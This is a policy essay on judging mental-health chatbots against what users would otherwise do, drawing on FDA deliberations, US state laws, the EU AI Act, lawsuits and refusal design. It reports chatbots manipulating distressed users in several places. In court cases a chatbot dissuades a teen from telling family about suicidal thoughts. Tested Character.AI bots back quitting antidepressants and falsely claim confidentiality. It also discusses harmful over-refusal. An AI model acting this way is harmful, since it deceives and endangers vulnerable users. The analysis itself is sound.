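Some errors come from comparing figures that measure different things. In the trials of online therapy courses, 9.1% of controls deteriorated, meaning that they worsened by more than measurement error would readily explain. When the researchers counted any worsening, even a single point, the figures were 35.3% of controls and 26.2% of people taking a course. A writer who compared the 26.2% with the 9.1% would wrongly conclude that the courses harm 17 people in every 100, although people taking a course did better than controls on both measures.

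Readers can also lose track of which people a percentage describes. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* reports that 35 to 40% of patients in therapy trials don't improve, and that 5 to 10% of those who don't improve get worse. That is only about 2 to 4% of all patients, so an assessor who put 5 to 10% into the formula would make therapy look more than twice as risky. Similarly, Platformer set OpenAI's weekly figures for users worldwide beside a yearly figure for Americans aged 18 to 25, 12.6% of whom had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

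| Error | How it shows in a report |
|---|---|
| No baseline | A count of distressed users or bad outcomes, with no figure for similar people without the chatbot |
| Treating exposure as harm | The report describes everyone who discussed suicide with a chatbot as a victim, or as a life saved |
| One alternative for everyone | "Better than nothing" or "worse than a therapist", with no estimate of how many users would have had either |
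| Treating available support as support used | The shares come from asking who has friends or insurance, without asking where people turned |
| Mismatched measures | The chatbot figure and the baseline use different thresholds, periods or populations |
| Ignoring selection | The report applies average therapy results to users without checking how ill they were beforehand |
| Treating added use as substitution | Users who still see a therapist count as having lost therapy |
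| Averaging deaths with symptoms | A single total of "adverse outcomes", with no separate figure for deaths |
| Treating no net effect as no harm | "No overall effect" becomes "safe", with no results for people at higher risk |
| False precision | One net figure, with no range and no break-even point |

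## Stating the baseline in regulation and court cases

Few rules on chatbots state what users would do without chatbots. Readers have to infer the baseline from the evidence a regulator requests, the products a law leaves on the market, or the services to which it refers users in trouble. Courts more openly compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but they do so one person at a time.

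### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices meant to diagnose or treat mental disorders. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the main test case, an adult with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try a prescription chatbot at home. The realistic baseline for this patient is whatever else the doctor can offer, such as medication or another appointment. In its questions to the committee, FDA (2025) also cited "insufficient access to mental health care providers". That describes a patient who can't find a therapist. Training more therapists wouldn't help the patient in the test case, who refuses to see one.

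The committee thought waiting lists "may not be ideal controls", and FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records its support for "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". Neither summary specifies which comparators, but FDA explained in its briefing paper for the meeting that trials typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except the therapy, because many people in behavioural trials improve on a placebo. For a chatbot, the control might be an equally friendly program that talks about hobbies.

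A trial that compares a therapy chatbot with a hobby chatbot shows whether the therapeutic content works, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient would do better with the chatbot than with usual care. Suppose depression scores fall by 5 points with the therapy chatbot, 5 with the hobby chatbot and 2 with usual care. The therapeutic content adds nothing, but the patient would still be 3 points better off with either chatbot than with usual care.

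The committee wanted stronger evidence for hypothetical devices that worked more independently. For versions sold without a prescription, members discussed requiring trials to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. A device could fail that test and still help people who would otherwise see no clinician. Members also worried that poorer patients would get chatbots while others got clinicians. For patients aged 21 and under, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, though they recognised that a device might help young people whose parents resist therapy.

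The baseline also depends on a device's route to market. Makers of high-risk devices must show independently that their products are safe and effective. For many lower-risk devices, the 510(k) route only requires the maker to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. If the FDA authorised the first therapy chatbot because it beat a waiting list, later chatbots might only need to match that first chatbot. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that 510(k) review was inappropriate for these products and that the alternative routes should require randomised trials.

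### What the FDA has done since

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app maker's website, reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition by 29 September 2026. In August the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper covering medical devices of all kinds. The paper stresses that it is not guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will need. The law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

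The FDA paper suggests a "competency-based approach" similar to how doctors are evaluated, as reported in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Companies might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The median clinician is a more realistic standard than an ideal answer written without time pressure. But comparing performance on the same task would not show how patients fare, and some patients have no clinician at all.

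The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly favours this trade. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that a trial tests one version of a model while monitoring continues as the model changes. The paper's monitoring options include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of conversations, and watching for drift in performance. These checks could show that a chatbot is getting worse, but none compares its users with similar people who don't use it.

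Some patients will get AI therapy before any of this is settled. In its TEMPO pilot, the FDA does not enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. It chose the company Limbic to take part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic's voice agent gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone to people with depression or anxiety who are covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Clinicians review each patient's progress and can take over.

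FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) acknowledges that the agency has not evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot. Manufacturers must report real-world data, but the announcement mentions no comparison group. The linked Medicare programme pays for results instead of sessions. If about 23% of untreated adults with depression recover within three months, as Whiteford and colleagues estimated, a programme that pays for every recovery will pay for many that would have happened anyway. Medicare could avoid this by following similar patients who don't get the voice agent.

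### Laws in Illinois, California and New York

In 2025, three American states passed laws based on different assumptions about what people should do instead of using a chatbot. The table describes the laws as passed.

| Law | Main requirements | Assumed alternative | What companies must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but not to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own | A licensed professional | Nothing about where users go |
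| California: SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to a crisis service. Users known to be minors get reminders to take a break | A crisis service, or time away from the chatbot | The number of crisis referrals issued each year, with reports starting in July 2027 |
| New York: AI companion law | Companion chatbots must detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. They must also regularly remind users that they are not human | A crisis service | Nothing about where users go |

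Illinois lawmakers wanted people who seek therapy to get it from a qualified person, but the law does not increase the number of therapists. Some people can still turn to peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials, which the law exempts, or to a general-purpose chatbot that does not offer therapy. If a therapy app leaves the state because of the law, the realistic alternative for many of its users may be ChatGPT. An assessor would then have to compare a product designed for mental health support with one that was not.

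California is the only one of the three to require a relevant count, but counting referrals doesn't show how many people act on them. If a company issues a million referrals, its report will look the same whether 2% or 30% of recipients call. The state could also require companies to report how many recipients reached a counsellor, though some of those people would have called anyway.

The reminders also rest on an untested assumption. At the FDA meeting, committee member Thomas Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do. More states are introducing measures to curb autonomous AI therapy, Fierce Healthcare reports. These states could require surveys of users before and after a law takes effect, which would cost little compared with enforcing the law.

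### "Would not have otherwise taken"

The European Union's AI Act includes a counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive someone into "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is reasonably likely to. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover, even if they did not intend the harm. Tappin found no baseline specified in the Act or its guidelines. "Otherwise" could mean having no AI, having a different version of the same AI, or getting information somewhere else. As of mid-2026, he knew of no major enforcement case that might settle which meaning applies.

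Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user that seeing her therapist would hurt its feelings, and she cancels the appointment. She would have gone if she had never used a chatbot, or if this one had not tried to make her feel guilty. But if the baseline is a rival companion that uses the same tactic, she would have cancelled anyway, so the first company would escape the ban.

The most sensible reading is therefore that the baseline is the same chatbot without the manipulative technique. This comparison isolates the conduct that the Act prohibits and prevents a company from defending itself by pointing to how lonely its users would be without the chatbot. It would not show whether the chatbot does more harm than good overall, but Article 5(1)(a) doesn't require that assessment.

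### Causation and design in court

A company sued over a suicide may argue that the person would otherwise have had nobody to talk to. A court also has to decide whether the person would have died anyway if the company had not acted wrongly (*but-for causation*), and whether the product was defective, which in many American states depends partly on whether a safer design was feasible.

Having nobody to talk to does not settle whether someone would have died. Many people with suicidal thoughts have no support and survive, while others die despite having a therapist and a loving family. Statistics on similar people can help a little. If a chatbot multiplies the risk of death in some group by RR and doesn't save anyone in it, then:

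**share of users' deaths that the chatbot caused = (RR − 1) ÷ RR**

A 10% increase in risk means a relative risk of 1.1, so the chatbot caused about 9% of the deaths. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and statistics alone would show that only if the risk had more than doubled. If the chatbot also saves some users, it has caused a larger share of the deaths than this calculation gives. Evidence about the individual can greatly raise or lower the probability that the chatbot caused the death. A chat log in which the chatbot talks someone out of telling his mother about his suicidal thoughts is strong evidence for the family, while a history of earlier attempts may help the company.

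The design test compares the chatbot with a safer version of itself. In California, a jury can find a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, after considering the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer alternative. The user's other sources of support don't affect whether the company could have built that alternative. They matter only indirectly, when the jury assesses the product's benefits.

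The two tests are then combined, because the family must also show that the defect contributed to the death. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to hide his plans from his family, but he would have told nobody without a chatbot either. He might have died in both cases. But if a safer version would have persuaded him to call his sister, and the call would have saved him, the defect contributed to his death. A company that compares its product only with no chatbot leaves out the most important comparison, which is with a safer version.

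The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI focus on design. According to *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), they portray the deaths as the predictable result of products with addictive and dangerous features, which the companies rushed to market without enough safeguards. The best-known case against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether a safer design would have saved him.

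The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically. OpenAI replied that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The first argument concerns but-for causation, or whether the harm would have happened without ChatGPT. The second concerns the chatbot's design and is weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still write something dangerous in the next message. Families and users filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and Tech Justice Law announced another three in October 2026, which are too recent for a verdict.

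### Clinical standards and the cost of delay

Consumer groups and professional bodies want companies to prove that a chatbot is safe before people rely on it for therapy. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's committee that chatbots can divert people from proven treatments. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted rigorous trials of any AI therapy tool and thought children should not use autonomous tools until trials show that those tools are safe and effective in adults. He also warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to defend themselves against claims by people they had harmed.

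Hengesbach and Winters, who work for two consumer organisations, tested five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI. Two eventually supported the tester's plan to come off antidepressants and supplied a personal schedule for doing so. One of these two also encouraged the tester to disregard the doctor's advice. All five claimed the conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allow it to share users' data. Five conversations can't show how often users receive such replies or act on them.

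Their case is strongest for rules that can be judged without estimating what users would otherwise do. A rule against false claims of confidentiality or professional training leaves people free to use the same chatbot, with accurate information about it, so it is hard to see what they would lose. Mandatory safety testing does require such an estimate, because it can delay products, and people will use something else in the meantime.

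The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access to useful tools. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the FDA's committee that unmet need was driving people to generative AI, and that well-designed wellness products could help them at low risk. The Chamber and Slingshot both have commercial interests in lighter rules. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, urged regulators to consider how widely people already use unregulated language models, and cautioned against demanding perfection when human performance is the benchmark.

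Jacobson's point is a problem for strict clinical standards. The FDA oversees products intended to treat a disorder, so a developer who claims to treat depression faces years of trials, while people can discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot today. If the trials take two years, the baseline for those two years is mostly whatever chatbot people already use. This suggests that regulators should consider general-purpose chatbots at the same time as products that claim to treat depression. It doesn't justify letting untested products make that claim, since nobody knows whether they would do better than ChatGPT.

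Each side tends to choose the baseline that supports its case. Trainum's warning applies to people who would otherwise get proven treatment, and Hull's argument to people who would not. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that such products showed the greatest benefit among people receiving no other care. Her testimony is consistent with both arguments and is a good reason to estimate how many users belong to each group before writing a rule for all of them.

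### What refusals do to users

Adam Raine's parents want chatbots to end certain conversations, but doing so might hurt some users. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), Ni and Yang argue that someone in distress may experience an abrupt refusal as rejection, feel ashamed and become less willing to seek help elsewhere. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The risk is plausible, especially for a person who has just disclosed something for the first time.

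Ni and Yang describe their article as a conceptual framework and call for empirical research, and their own evidence is thin. They present one anonymous post by a user who felt distressed and helpless after a safety warning interrupted a conversation, and they quote others who found refusals "arbitrary" or said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". People who accepted a refusal and phoned a friend had less reason to post about it, so these reactions can't show how often refusals do harm. They also can't show how the same users would have fared if the conversation had continued.

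Ni and Yang propose that chatbots refuse in stages. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's distress, explain its limits in plain language and offer a choice, such as drafting a message to someone they trust or planning a call to a helpline. It would then help them take that step. This seems kinder than a stock message, but it might keep someone in danger talking to a machine for longer. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to a short or a staged refusal, with the same crisis contacts in both, and asking whether they reached a person and how they felt the next day.

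The FDA's discussion paper treats excessive caution as a fault. Innolitics reports that a device would score lower for refusing requests within its proper scope, and that sending every patient to an emergency department counts as harm. This guards against a company making its chatbot look safe by making it too cautious to help. But such a benchmark measures only how often a chatbot refuses, and a refusal is harmful only if the user would have done better if the chatbot had answered.

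Evidence on wider restrictions is only slightly better. The survey of former Ash users shows where some of them went, but not whether losing the app left them worse off. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask where restricted users will go, but not enough evidence to assume they will be harmed.

### A statement of the baseline

A legislature or regulator could make its assumptions visible by attaching a short statement to any rule that restricts chatbots:

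> We expect this rule to change the number of [population] who [outcome] within [period] by [range], compared with leaving the law as it is. We assume that affected users will [alternatives and shares]. This estimate comes from [source], and its main weakness is [weakness]. If users instead [second set of alternatives and shares], the change would be [range]. We will review the rule by [date], using [data], and reconsider it if [finding].

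The wording follows the template for an estimand, but adds where the estimate comes from, a second baseline and a commitment to check.

Suppose a country proposes to ban companion chatbots for minors, and 100,000 people there aged 13 to 17 use one at least weekly. If the law stayed as it is, 12% of these teenagers, or 12,000, would deteriorate over a year. All the figures in this example are invented. The table shows two views of what the teenagers might do under the ban.

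| What they do under the ban | Risk of deterioration | Share, main estimate | Share, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their companion by giving a false age | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Move to a less careful companion that ignores the law | 16% | 10% | 20% |
| Use a general-purpose chatbot | 11% | 25% | 25% |
| Confide in a friend or relative | 9% | 20% | 10% |
| Seek no support | 13% | 15% | 15% |
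| **Overall risk** | | **11.7%** | **12.4%** |

The ban prevents 300 cases under the main estimate and adds 400 under the second. The ranges in the statement below allow for a risk of 14% to 18% with the less careful companion.

> Among people aged 13 to 17 who use a companion chatbot at least weekly when the ban starts on 1 January 2028, we expect 100 to 500 fewer to deteriorate within 12 months than if the law stayed as it is. We assume that 30% will evade the ban, 10% will move to a less careful companion, 25% will use a general-purpose chatbot, 20% will confide in someone they know and 15% will seek no support. The closest evidence for these shares is a survey of people who lost a different app, and few of them replied. If 20% move to a less careful companion and only 10% confide in someone, the ban could cause between 0 and 800 extra cases. We will review the ban by 30 June 2029, using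 surveys of the same teenagers before and after it starts, and reconsider it if more than 14% have moved to less careful companions.

The 14% in the last sentence is the break-even point. Each additional percentage point of users who move to a less careful companion instead of confiding in someone adds 0.07 points to the overall risk, so an increase of about 4 points from the original 10% cancels out the benefit. Researchers could check this share directly with the surveys, but to check the number of cases they would also need a comparison group, such as 18-year-olds whom the ban does not cover. The legislature should publish separate estimates for deaths and for children who have not yet started using companions.

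Legislators might support the ban even if they found the second estimate more likely. Some may believe, as Turkle does, that companies should not offer children a substitute for human relationships, whatever those children would otherwise do. They can vote for the ban for that reason, but they should say so instead of promising that fewer teenagers will deteriorate.
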